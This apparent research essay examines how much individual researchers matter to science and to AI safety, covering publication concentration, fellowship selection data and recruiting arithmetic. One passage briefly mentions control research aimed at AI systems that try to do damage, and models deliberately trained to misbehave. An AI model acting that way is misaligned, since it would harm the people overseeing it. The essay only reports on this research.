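Price proposed a simple explanation for Merton's figures. Imagine 1,000 apples and 1,000 blindfolded people who each pick one at random, several of them sometimes reaching for the same apple. The number of hands on each apple follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of one. This comes close to Merton's counts, except for discoveries with many discoverers:

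| Independent discoverers | Merton's cases | Price's model, per 1,000 apples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 1 |

In this model, chance leaves 37% of the apples untouched, so a discovery is not inevitable even when it is ready to be made. The model also gives an estimate of how often an individual matters. If a discovery has λ other successful discoverers on average, the chance that there are none is e^(−λ). For λ = 1 this is 37%, so in about 63% of cases someone else would have made the discovery in the same period. The estimate is fragile because Merton's list includes only discoveries with several discoverers. Nobody counted those with a single discoverer, so the 37% comes entirely from the shape of the curve.

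Critics have also questioned whether the people on such lists discovered the same thing. Ogburn and Thomas included entries as broad as the steamboat, which covers machines of different designs. Historians credit the conservation of energy to about a dozen scientists between 1830 and 1850, but Kuhn concluded that no two of them had said the same thing. Their ideas looked like one discovery only after later physicists had worked out the theory that connected them. This objection is especially relevant to young fields, where people have yet to develop such a theory.

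In *My scientific genealogy and the Toronto ACDC Laboratory, 1988–2022*, a biomedical scientist guesses that others would have found the double helix structure of DNA within a year or two of Watson and Crick. If so, Watson and Crick brought the work that followed forward by a year or two.

### Whether individuals matter more in young fields

The simplest argument that individuals matter more in a young field is that few people work in it. In Price's model, cutting the number of people per open problem to a quarter lowers λ from 1 to 0.25 and raises the chance that nobody else makes a given discovery in the same period from 37% to 78%. This agrees with Luria's recollection of how few people shared his approach to phage. But the argument assumes that nobody outside the field is close to the same result. Kornberg's chemists contributed to the same revolution without belonging to the phage group,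 so counting only a field's members can make its leaders seem harder to replace than they are.

Members of a young field also have more freedom to choose its direction. For example, Delbrück's agreement on seven phages changed what other researchers could do with their results, an effect that would not show up in a single highly cited paper. Neglected genes tend to stay neglected and the most-cited papers tend to stay the most cited, which is evidence that early choices can last. This doesn't show that one person usually makes those choices, or that another person would have chosen worse.

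There is better evidence that founders affect the field by training others. The effect of expelling professors on German doctoral students shows that good teachers can matter greatly even in a mature science. The phage course shows how quickly training can enlarge a small field, and its effect spread well beyond Delbrück's own students. Pollock (2004) writes in *Talking Science* that the course trained many of the leaders of molecular genetics during the 1950s.

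Founders could also hold a field back, as star scientists in biomedicine seem to have done in their subfields. It is unclear whether this would be worse in a young field. Azoulay and colleagues note that earlier studies found little evidence that established scientists accept a new paradigm more slowly than novices. They suggest that scientists would lose too much by ignoring a convincing new paradigm, while in normal science powerful people have more room to favour their own approach. They also suggest that the prospect of controlling a new field might encourage people to take the risk of starting one.

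Measuring people's contributions is harder in a young field. *Science advances one funeral at a time*, an essay on scientific institutions, cites Kuhn's argument that scientists can fairly easily rank work within a paradigm but can hardly compare the merits of rival paradigms. The larger effect of a Hughes appointment on papers about newer topics suggests that people may rely on reputation instead. Together with Newman's results, this is a good reason to trust citation counts less in a new field than in an old one.

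Researchers in a young field also risk choosing a direction that everyone later abandons. Suppose that individual output has σ = 1, that only one direction in five survives, and that all work in the others turns out to be worthless. The top 1% of all researchers are then the top 5% of those in the surviving direction, and they produce Φ(1 − 1.64), or about 26%, of the valuable output. If every direction survived, the figure would be 9%. A recruiter who knew exactly how productive everyone would be, but not which direction would survive, could at best pick 1% of researchers who produce 9% of the valuable output on average.

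Abandoned directions can therefore make a field's history look much more dependent on a few people without making those people any easier to find. Recruiters have a better chance if some researchers are good at choosing directions. Delbrück perhaps was with phage, but his choice of *Phycomyces* is a reason to doubt how reliable his judgement was.

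## How concentrated published AI safety research is

There seems to be no published figure for the share of AI safety papers or citations that belongs to the field's top 1% of researchers. Existing counts report the most prolific authors, the number of people who appear only once, or the most cited organisations. It is also unclear which papers such a figure should cover, because AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) could take 1,775 AI ethics papers from the proceedings of two conferences. For AI safety, they had to assemble 1,780 papers, partly by collecting the work of 35 laboratories and researchers named in earlier surveys. A list made this way would exaggerate concentration, because it includes some people who were chosen for their perceived importance.

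### Forum posts and preprints

The most detailed count of authors is now several years old. In their 2022 map of the literature, Kirchner and colleagues analysed 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a curated website where researchers share ideas quickly, and 707 papers from the preprint server arXiv. Most authors had written fewer than five of these articles, but six had written more than 60. Kirchner and colleagues also listed the five most prolific authors in each of their five clusters, which gives a rough measure of concentration:

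| Cluster | Articles | Articles by the top five authors, added up | Share of the top five, at most | Share of the most prolific author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | 988 | 444 | 45% | 16% |
| Agent alignment (systems that act in an environment) | 567 | 163 | 29% | 10% |
| Value alignment (learning what people want) | 670 | 165 | 25% | 8% |
| AI governance | 383 | 70 | 18% | 5% |
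| Tool alignment (systems such as language models) | 593 | 75 | 13% | 3% |

The shares of the top five are upper bounds because an article two of them wrote together counts twice. The last column is a lower bound, since the other four might have written all their articles with the most prolific author. In alignment foundations, the true share is probably close to 45%, because theoretical work appeared mostly on the Forum, where posts tended to have one author or a small team. In agent alignment, most articles were preprints, which often have longer author lists, so the true share could be well below 29%.

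These bounds also depend on the cluster totals, which add up to 3,201, although Kirchner and colleagues collected only 2,845 articles and do not explain the difference. If the totals are too high but the counts for individual authors are right, the upper bound for alignment foundations would be about 51%.

Kirchner and colleagues also do not report how many authors each cluster had, so we can't tell what percentage of authors the top five represent. If alignment foundations had 100 authors, the top five would be the top 5%, and a lognormal distribution with σ = 1.5 would give them 45% of the articles. That distribution is only slightly more unequal than the one for Lotka's chemists. If the cluster had 500 authors, the top five would be the top 1%, and σ would have to be 2.2 to give them the same share, far above the σ for any of the counts of papers in established sciences.

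Even an exact share would measure only how much people wrote. A Forum post needs no reviewer's approval and can be a short note, and an author can publish the same argument as one paper or ten posts. The most prolific author, Stuart Armstrong, had at least 239 articles across four clusters, about 8% of the whole collection, but that count doesn't measure how many of them other people used. Alignment foundations is also the oldest part of the field, so its leading authors had the most time to accumulate posts.

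The clusters also include people who mainly work on other subjects. The two most prolific authors in agent alignment, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel, are best known for their work on robot learning. Part of that cluster's concentration may therefore come from robotics labs that publish a lot.

The collection also missed many recent preprints. Kirchner and colleagues had extended a 2020 bibliography by hand, and the number of preprints in it fell sharply after 2019. When they trained a classifier to find more, they found that the number of relevant preprints had grown as fast as the number of Forum posts. The missing papers were probably mostly applied, so the original count gives too much weight to theoretical work, where a few people wrote the most.

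### Authors who appear only once

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) covered far more people. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics or safety, held between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 216 keywords and used a language model to discard irrelevant matches. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors, with about half the papers on safety and half on ethics. Only 4,564 authors had two or more of these papers. The other 78% had one, compared with the 61% that Lotka's law predicts.

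This higher figure does not mean that output is more concentrated. Under a power law, it would imply a smaller share for the people at the top. A figure of 78% corresponds to an exponent of about 2.7, at which the top 1% of a large population would write about 15% of the papers, close to the 16% for Lotka's chemists.

The figure could arise even if everyone were equally productive. If people published at random, with an average of about half a relevant paper each over the whole period, 78% of those who published at all would have exactly one paper.

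Some of the one-time authors would have appeared again over a longer period. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a study of how mathematicians use AI, found that papers were spread more evenly among authors in almost every single month than over all months together, because some authors kept returning. A longer period could similarly make AI safety look more unequal while reducing the share of one-time authors, so that share is a poor guide to concentration.

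Long author lists also have a large effect on the share of authors who appear only once. If 16,126 people have one paper and the other 4,564 have at least two, the papers must average at least 3.9 authors each. If a professor publishes five papers, each with three new students who then leave research, 15 of the 16 authors (94%) appear only once. In Lotka's tables, which credit only senior authors, this group would be one person with five papers.

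Fractional counting would reduce this problem. *Coauthorship and citation in scientific publishing* (2013) applies it to a large set of papers and finds a Gini coefficient of 0.70. Roytburg and Miller did not report a corresponding figure for AI safety.

Many one-time authors are probably established researchers who mainly work on other subjects. The two filters kept only about 6% of the conference papers, so someone who had written 16 of them on randomly chosen subjects would have one left on average. In Roytburg and Miller's filtered data, that person looks the same as a student who wrote one paper and quit.

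The available breakdown gives a misleading figure for safety alone. Among authors whose papers matched only safety keywords, 87% appear once, compared with 39% of those whose papers matched both safety and ethics keywords. But each additional paper is another chance to match a keyword from the other subject, so prolific safety researchers tend to fall into the mixed group. This would happen even if safety and ethics researchers were equally prolific.

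### Well-connected authors

Roytburg and Miller mainly studied how AI safety and AI ethics are connected. They linked authors who had written a paper together, leaving out people with only one paper, and found the shortest chain of coauthors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, were on 58% of these chains.

This figure looks very high, but people with many coauthors are on many paths in any network. Roytburg and Miller therefore made two comparisons. They shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the authors while keeping the network as it was, and they rewired the network at random while keeping each person's number of coauthors:

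| | Paths through the top 1% | Paths through the top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Actual network | 58% | 88% |
| Labels shuffled | 53% | 86% |
| Network rewired | 38% | 77% |

Fifty-eight percent of the paths run through the top 1%. Differences in the number of coauthors would alone put 38% there. The way research groups are connected adds another 15 percentage points, but it would do so however one divided the authors into two camps. Only the remaining 5 points are specific to safety and ethics, though they are statistically significant (p < 0.01).

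Roytburg and Miller also describe the connection between the two communities as extremely fragile. After they removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of paths through the top 1% fell to zero in the actual network and in both random comparisons. After 200 removals, the share of paths through the top 5% had fallen from 88% to 51% in the actual network, from 86% to 48% with shuffled labels and from 77% to 18% in the rewired network. By these figures, connectivity fell more slowly in the actual network than in the random comparisons, although Roytburg and Miller write that it fell much faster.

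Authors who list different employers on different papers also seem to connect researchers across the field, according to *What holds AI safety together?*, an analysis by social science doctoral students. The students picked 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 that people in the field regard as its canon. The papers had 1,815 authors. Fewer than 10% of them had several affiliations, but these people made up more than 60% of those above the 75th percentile for betweenness, a measure of how many of the shortest paths between other authors in the network run through a person. The students suggest that a handful of superstar researchers have an outsize influence on collaboration.

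Much of this pattern could be due to some authors having more papers. Someone with a single paper can't be on a shortest path between two other people, because everyone on that paper is already directly linked, and can't change employers between papers. Both betweenness and the chance of having several affiliations therefore rise with the number of papers, so a fair test would compare authors with the same number of papers.

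The results also depend on which papers were sampled. A commenter pointed out that MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, had alone contributed to about 185 papers, nearly as many as the entire sample. Sampling famous papers also tends to make their authors look central. Neither network measures output, since the head of a large laboratory would be on many paths in the network even if students did most of the work.

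### Organisations and their citations

The broadest data on organisations come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University. The national shares on ETO's *AI safety* page imply a total of about 56,000 English-language articles from 2019 to 2024. The ten most prolific organisations, led by Carnegie Mellon University, had authors on at most 8% of them. Among highly cited articles, the ten leading organisations had authors on at most 18%. Both figures are upper bounds because an article written jointly by several organisations is counted once for each.

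Citations are heavily concentrated in a small share of articles. Based on ETO's averages, highly cited articles make up 14% of all articles with American authors but have 68% of the citations. The pattern is similar in the neighbouring field of AI bias, where *Whose fairness?* (2026) examines 692 papers and finds that most have few citations while a handful have very many. An organisation's citation total therefore depends heavily on whether it produced one of the highly cited papers.

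ETO defines AI safety very broadly. Its report *The state of global AI safety research* lists algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning among its themes. If the about 600 people who worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 had written all the articles, each would have had to publish about 16 a year. Most of the authors must therefore work mainly on other things.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* makes a narrower count, covering three leading machine-learning conferences. It used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted between 2019 and 2026 by title and abstract, and counted 2,328 as AI safety. Google DeepMind had authors on 107 of these, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. MATS led the most papers, with 48 (about 2% of the safety papers), although the method favoured non-profit organisations over companies.

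The annual number of these papers grew from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, before the last of the 2026 conferences. Most of the growth came from outside specialist safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with available text did. A top share calculated for everyone who writes such papers would therefore mostly describe people whom no safety organisation employs or funds.

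*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies with six American universities, splitting the credit for each paper according to its authors' affiliations. For research on safety and reliability published between January 2020 and March 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities. Of these three, only Google DeepMind also had more papers than any university.

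The exact totals are available for generative AI as a whole, which includes a lot of work that has nothing to do with safety:

| Institution | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| Stanford | 828 | 19,701 | 24 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 878 | 17,030 | 19 |

OpenAI had less than a tenth as many papers as Carnegie Mellon but more citations. The data didn't include OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback, which had about 13,000 citations. Including it would have raised OpenAI's total by nearly three-quarters.

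Strauss and colleagues estimate that, after adjusting for subject, a company's paper has about 4.5 times the odds of a university's of being among the most-cited 1%. This doesn't show that company researchers are better, because companies also have more computing power and better access to the newest models, and their papers attract more attention. Companies also hire many academics. The comparison can't separate what these people would have achieved anywhere from what the company added.

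### Small groups and large research agendas

Full-time safety staff are less evenly spread than papers. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists 70 technical organisations and research groups, three of which had closed, with an estimated 645 staff. The ten largest account for 46% of the staff. More than half of the groups have five people or fewer, and several have only one. The list has errors, such as two entries for Apart Research, and it misses people who work on safety at organisations that do not describe themselves as safety organisations.

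In such a small group, one person can do most of the work in a research direction. If that person stopped, the field's total output would hardly change, but the direction might disappear. Whether this matters depends on how good the direction is, which staff and paper counts don't measure.

At the other extreme, some directions have no leader. Arb Research, a consultancy, reviewed technical AI safety in 2025 and sorted about 800 papers and posts into some 70 agendas. It estimated that more than 500 people work on what it calls iterative alignment, which means adjusting the behaviour of current models by training them on their outputs. The review's *Methodology* page describes this agenda as "enormous, leaderless and unselfconscious". The agenda alone would account for most of the 645 staff in the other list, so the two sources clearly differ on who works on AI safety.

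Arb Research also grouped agendas less by charismatic leaders and more by type of solution than it had the year before. The field may now depend less on particular people, but the change could equally reflect how the reviewers preferred to organise their list. The *Methodology* page warns that being left out of the review is not strong evidence that a paper or researcher is unimportant.

### Contributions that the counts miss

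Much AI safety work never becomes public. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that companies and universities published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep drop at Google DeepMind. They mention competition and the company's shift from pure research to products as possible reasons. Someone who designs an internal safety system may greatly affect how a company's models behave without publishing anything. Counting this work could make output look more or less concentrated, depending on whether the people who do it also publish a lot.

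Some well-known research topics are also nearly absent from conferences. Of the 2,328 papers in *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, only nine are about control, which tries to prevent AI systems from doing damage even if they are trying to. Only five are about model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the misbehavior. People who work on these topics publish mostly elsewhere, such as in preprints, reports and blog posts. A leading researcher on control could therefore be missing from the conference data.

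Publication counts capture only some mentoring. Google DeepMind's researchers were on 107 of the conference papers, but the company led only 42. In the paper reporting the count, such gaps are taken as a sign of how often company researchers coauthor and mentor work that others lead. But a mentor may be listed as an author, thanked in the acknowledgements or not mentioned at all. Oettl used acknowledgements to find immunologists whose help mattered more than their own citations suggested. A similar study of AI safety could start with the fellowship programmes, several of which publish lists of their papers.

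People who build institutions get even less credit in these counts. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of the conference papers, and no other philanthropic funder appears in more than ten. Whoever decided on those grants may have influenced more papers than any author, though many of the recipients might have found other support. The founders of MATS likewise made it easier for others to write papers that don't list the founders as authors.

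None of the counts measures how much a paper reduced the risk from AI. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* reports that language models were poor at scoring papers by their relevance to extreme risks, and that even human judgements could conflict. OpenAI's paper on human feedback, which has 13,000 citations, illustrates the difficulty. Its method makes models follow instructions better, and such work also helped to make the company's products successful. Someone who thinks faster commercial progress is dangerous could regard the paper as harmful, while someone else could regard it as one of the most useful in the field.

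## Whom to recruit for AI safety: the positions and the arithmetic

There is no measure of how much each researcher reduces the risk from AI, so recruiters rely largely on their own experience. Some want to look for a few exceptional people, and others want to train many good ones. Most of their arguments, though, depend on quantities that we can at least estimate.

### A few exceptional people or many good ones

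Some long-standing members of the field argue that recruiters should aim only at the very best people. One of them used to think the field's early members had been lucky to take advanced AI seriously before most academics did, but now thinks they were unusually good. On this view, recruiting a lot of people and hoping that something comes of it makes little sense, and people who need a softened message, or reassurance that respected people already agree, seldom think clearly enough about the subject to help.

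The same advocate admits to having needed a lot of reassurance before joining, so recruiters who ignored people who need it would have missed this advocate.

Others accept that a few people make most of the progress on hard problems but still favour broad outreach. They argue that finding the best people takes a lot of resources and is error-prone, while spreading the main arguments widely takes few resources and reaches able people who lack confidence. One of these critics ran about eight retreats for some 60 people in 2022 and 2023. Of the participants they got to know well enough to judge, they thought only two had a firm grasp of the core ideas. The critic mainly blamed introductory courses for teaching a diluted version of the subject, though the result could also mean that talent is rare.

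The early members may also have been lucky. About a dozen people who attended one college between 2017 and 2020 now work full-time in AI safety, far more than from other colleges at the same university. They probably influenced one another, which would explain how they joined the field but not how good they are.

Early members also chose many of the questions the field works on and wrote some of the material newcomers learned from. This would make them seem unusually insightful even if later recruits were just as able, much as early papers in Newman's model collect more citations whatever their content, so the impression that the best thinkers arrived first is weak evidence about ability.

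### What employers want

MATS, the fellowship programme, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, after 31 similar interviews in 2024. It sorts AI safety talent into three types. Connectors devise new research approaches, iterators run experiments quickly within existing ones, and amplifiers manage people and projects or explain the work to others.

In 2024, safety teams at the large AI companies mostly wanted iterators, and organisations with 10 to 30 staff mostly wanted amplifiers. Small organisations usually existed to pursue their founder's idea, so they had little use for more connectors. In the later interviews, technical organisations still preferred iterators, but most expected connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over routine experiments.

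These interviews are good evidence about vacancies but weaker evidence about what the field needs. An organisation built around one research agenda has little reason to hire someone with a rival agenda, however valuable that person might be to the field. MATS itself suggests that producing people who set new agendas may be worth more than adding staff to existing ones.

Employers also told MATS that they hire very selectively because senior researchers can supervise only a few people well. They trust a recommendation from a colleague they know more than interviews or publications. They think three-month fellowship projects are often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision.

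Some also complain that the field trains too many researchers and too few people for other roles. By one count, it has more than 20 full-time fellowships, only three of them for non-researchers. Yet when 25 leaders in effective altruism were asked which skills were most valuable to recruit for, they put leadership, policy expertise and media engagement at the top. On the podcast Into AI Safety, Ryan Kidd of MATS called amplifiers the low-hanging fruit of building the field.

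Selecting for research ability excludes many potential managers. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. If a fellowship takes the top 3% by research ability, and research ability correlates with management ability at 0.5, about three-quarters of the top 1% of managers would miss the cut. This doesn't worry some experienced hiring managers, because they find it easier to teach a researcher to manage than to teach a manager enough about the research to set priorities. That is a good argument for positions that require technical judgement, but a weaker one for jobs like running an office or a media campaign.

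### How accurately programmes can choose

With σ = 1.5, the most productive tenth of people produce about 59% of all output. Even if recruiters can foresee a third of the variance, the tenth they choose in advance produce only about 34%. The case for concentrating on a few people therefore depends heavily on whether recruiters can realistically foresee that much.

The best data from AI safety come from MATS (2026), which analysed its own selection process. About 2,200 people applied to its summer 2026 programme, and 120 received offers. No ratings from that programme were available yet, so MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compared the applications of fellows in three earlier cohorts with the ratings their mentors later gave them. The applications accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variance in ratings. MATS summarises this as less than 25%, although two of the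 three figures are higher.

The data include only 55 to 67 fellows per cohort. With so few people and several predictors, chance alone would account for 5% to 17% of the variance, depending on how one counts the predictors. The 8% falls within that range, so it is not evidence of predictive power.

A bias in the other direction is probably larger. Mentors rated only the people who got in, and because selection was demanding, those people's applications differed much less than those of the whole pool. If a forecast explained a third of the variance among 2,200 applicants and a programme took the 120 with the best forecasts, the same forecast would explain only about 7% of the variance among those 120. So the MATS data are compatible with a third, or even more, but can't confirm it. They do support MATS's more modest conclusion that ranking people within the top fifth of applicants is largely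 guesswork.

The same bias weakens one of MATS's recommendations. In three cohorts, scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but did not correlate with mentors' ratings, so MATS suggests giving the test little or no weight. But fellows who got in despite a low coding score probably had other strengths, which would hide any benefit of coding ability among those admitted. Dropping the test might let in people who code much worse than any fellow so far.

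Employers told MATS that the most important and elusive skill is research taste, the judgement researchers use to choose questions and experiments. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* describes a test in which 393 applicants assessed a hypothetical research direction. Mentors ranked 47% of applicants in the test's top category as people they might take, compared with 12% of those in the lowest. If we pick one ranked and one unranked applicant at random, the ranked one has the higher test score 63% of the time. The main application score does about as well, at 62%.

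The two scores were almost uncorrelated, so using both should work better than using either alone. If both follow bell curves, the combination would pick out the ranked applicant about 68% of the time. However, the mentors passed over most of the high scorers whom MATS had flagged for cheating with AI, so they seem to have known the test results. The test may therefore have influenced the decisions it appears to predict.

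Mentors have less direct control over publications. In MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, the corresponding figures for predicting which fellows later published were 72% to 78%. These are too high because MATS fitted and tested each model on the same few dozen people.

### What a place costs

Whether to take few people or many also depends on what each one costs. Let the average candidate's output be 1, and let s be the spread of the logarithm of the forecasts, which is σ√r when recruiters can foresee a fraction r of the variance. A candidate whose forecast is z standard deviations above the average then has an expected output of

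e^(sz − s²/2).

A programme should accept everyone whose expected output exceeds the cost of a place, including supervisors' time. A cost of 2 means that the same money and time, spent elsewhere, would produce twice as much as the average candidate. With σ = 1.5, the fraction of candidates worth accepting is:

| Cost of a place | 10% of variance foreseeable | A third foreseeable | All foreseeable |
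|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89% | 64% | 39% |
| 1 | 41% | 33% | 23% |
| 2 | 4% | 11% | 11% |
| 5 | Almost nobody | 1% | 3% |

The table shows that a recruiter who can't tell candidates apart should accept most of them when places are cheap but almost none when places are expensive, because then no candidate looks promising enough to justify the cost.

Much of the disagreement about outreach may therefore come from people thinking of different activities. An online course costs little per person and should be open to nearly everyone. A year of close supervision by a leading researcher is expensive and should go to a small fraction of candidates. The course also produces work that improves later forecasts.

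Programmes often have a fixed number of places. If σ were 1.5 among MATS's 2,200 applicants and a third of the variance were foreseeable, the 120 with the best forecasts would produce 4.2 times as much per person as the average applicant. Doubling the places to 240 would raise the group's total output by about 55%. Keeping 120 places but improving the forecasts to capture half the variance would raise it by 27%. Adding enough good mentors to double the places would therefore help more than improving selection by that much. It would take many new mentors, because MATS places its 120 or so fellows with about 100 mentors.

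These figures assume that rejected applicants contribute nothing, which is too pessimistic, especially for the strongest. Some supporters of a narrow search think the best people will find the field without outreach. If a third of the variance is predictable, the top tenth of candidates by forecast produce on average 3.4 times as much as the average candidate, and the next tenth 1.7 times as much. If half of the top tenth would have joined the field anyway and nobody in the next tenth would have, a programme adds just as much by accepting the next tenth as by accepting the top tenth.

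A programme may also improve the people it selects. In MATS's survey of former fellows, 32 credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CVs, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Respondents chose to take part, so they are probably more successful and more grateful than most former fellows. Better CVs and references also mainly affect who gets a job, which adds little to the field's output if another good candidate would have taken the job.

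### The sum of the work or the best idea

The calculations so far add up everyone's output. If solving alignment depends on one exceptional contribution, a narrow search looks better. With 1,000 candidates and a third of the variance foreseeable, the 100 with the best forecasts would produce 34% of the total output. But they would include the single most productive person about 76% of the time, because that person usually combines good luck with unusually strong foreseeable qualities. If only 10% of the variance were foreseeable, these figures would fall to 21% and 39%.

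This result assumes that forecasts work as well for breakthroughs as for ordinary research, but they may work worse. A person with a new approach can seem mistaken to evaluators from an established school, and if the evaluators share a wrong view of the problem, everyone they choose may share it too. Suppose only one of five research directions will succeed, and nobody knows which. Putting 100 people in one direction leaves a 20% chance that anyone is working on the right one, while putting 20 in each makes it certain. The expected number of people on the right direction is 20 either way, but a field that needs only one success is better off spreading people across all five.

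The number of researchers also matters less if they get in each other's way or duplicate work. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of how AI will speed up its own development, assumes that four times as many programmers working in parallel achieve about twice as much. If the same held for safety research, 100 people chosen in advance from 1,000 would make about 7% more progress than all 1,000. If progress were proportional to total output, they would make a third as much. Safety research is probably between these two cases, since people can work separately on many of its questions.

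A dispute in June 2026 was partly about what kind of progress alignment needs. *PSA*, a forum post, argued that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI (systems far more capable than people). It listed the Alignment Research Center, parts of Google DeepMind and scattered individuals as exceptions, and classed most other safety work, such as evaluations and policy, as indirect. Its two writers later called the original title unnecessarily provocative and said they had no strong view on where to draw the line between direct and indirect work.

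A reply to *PSA* put the number of people doing direct alignment work at a few hundred. It counted people who improve the supervision of current models, study how training generalises or examine models' internals, because many of those techniques will probably stay useful as AI becomes more capable. Developers might also align slightly superhuman systems first and use them to help align the next ones. Critics of incremental work doubt that methods that depend on a model's weaknesses will work on a superintelligence.

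If the reply is right, progress comes mainly from many separate improvements, and hundreds of competent people can contribute. If the critics are right, most of those improvements may not matter, and the field needs someone to find a method that keeps working. The choice of definition also changes how much one recruit matters. An average recruit adds 3.3% to the workforce of a group of 30, but 0.33% to that of a group of 300.

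### Helping and blocking others

A recruit's effect on colleagues can matter more than the recruit's own work. Suppose one senior researcher produces four times as much as the average candidate but supervises nobody. Another produces only twice as much as the average candidate, but supervises five average candidates who could not otherwise have joined. The second researcher adds as much output as seven average candidates, and the first as much as four. The output of star scientists' collaborators fell after the stars died, which is evidence that such effects are real, though not that they are this large.

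Prominent people can also keep others away from a subject, as star scientists in biomedicine seem to have done. If a prominent researcher's influence leads ten average researchers to choose work that is a fifth less valuable, the field loses the output of two average researchers. Hiring through personal recommendations could strengthen that influence. MATS found that, of all the reference types, a reference from an AI safety organisation best predicted selection, but it predicted mentors' ratings only modestly. Employers may know more than an application shows, or they may favour people from familiar circles. Mentors rated only the people who got in, so the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

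### When AI systems do much of the research

AI can already do a lot of the programming that research requires. In July 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a note on Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. The note argues that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone have more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. In November, METR reported that AI models were quickly improving at skills relevant to AI research, but it also discussed limits in their judgement.

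If AI carries out the experiments, people may contribute mainly by choosing them. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) describe a stage at which AI systems match the best human programmers and leading scientists direct large teams of these systems. They guess that writing code 100 times faster would make AI research only about five times faster, because people would still have to decide what to test and wait for the results.

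How much people differ in making those decisions is very uncertain. The AI Futures Project models research taste as lognormal and assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. This implies σ = 0.42, so the top 1% would account for about 3% of all taste and the top 10% for 20%. Paper counts are far more unequal, with σ often above 1. The evidence for the shape of the curve is thin because it comes from a survey with 12 responses.

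On these numbers, AI could make researchers' output more equal. If σ is now 1.15, as counts of Polish scientists' papers suggest, and AI removes every difference except taste, the top 1%'s share of output would fall from 12% to 3%. People who have good ideas but program slowly would gain the most.

AI could also make researchers' output less equal, because people with better taste may get more AI systems to direct. If someone with twice the taste also gets twice the resources, and output rises in proportion to both, that person produces four times as much. This doubles σ to 0.85 and raises the top 1%'s share to 7%. If they get four times the resources, σ is 1.27 and the share is 15%. A model that averages everyone's taste, as the AI Futures Project's does, leaves out this possibility. In the extreme case, one person's taste sets the direction for a whole organisation.

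Experience in industry gives some support for larger differences. Employers told MATS that senior engineers use AI tools much more effectively than junior ones, who often accept badly designed code that someone later has to rewrite. The employers expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years. These are impressions from interviews. Better tools could also reduce the advantage of experience.

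If taste becomes more important, recruiters will need to recognise it, but current researchers have trouble agreeing on what good taste is. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could predict which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Ten researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussions, researchers preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time, while chance would give 50%.

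Baig and colleagues report that agreement rose to 68% after discussion for judgements that researchers made with strong confidence, though this figure comes from only 65 comparisons. Across all judgements, agreement fell slightly after discussion, to 49%. The final test consists of 92 pairs for which one researcher had a strong and confident preference. Other researchers agreed with those preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and no other model clearly beat chance.

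Researchers can be fairly good at picking the better of two proposals and still often disagree. If each of two researchers independently picks the better proposal with probability a, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². They would agree 53% of the time if each were right 62% of the time, and 68% of the time if each were right 80% of the time. But researchers who share a mistaken assumption would agree often and still be wrong.

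The proposals in this test had also passed several rounds of filtering by the same AI system, so they probably differed less in quality than ordinary proposals do. A commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each one, including discussion. More time would have helped with the 17% of disagreements in which one researcher had misread the proposal. But more careful reading would not resolve the 23% that Baig and colleagues attribute to different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalise, or the 21% they attribute to different views on how to weigh a proposal's importance, tractability and novelty. So when a referee praises a candidate's taste, it may mainly be because the two favour the same kind of research.

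AI may eventually choose experiments better than any person, and differences between human researchers would then matter much less. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated a median of about four months between AI that matches the best programmers and AI that matches the best researchers, though they stressed that their forecast relied heavily on intuition. Such a short gap would favour people who can already do research. Two years of training would use up a fifth of a recruit's useful time if human researchers remain important for ten more years, but two-thirds if they remain important for only three.
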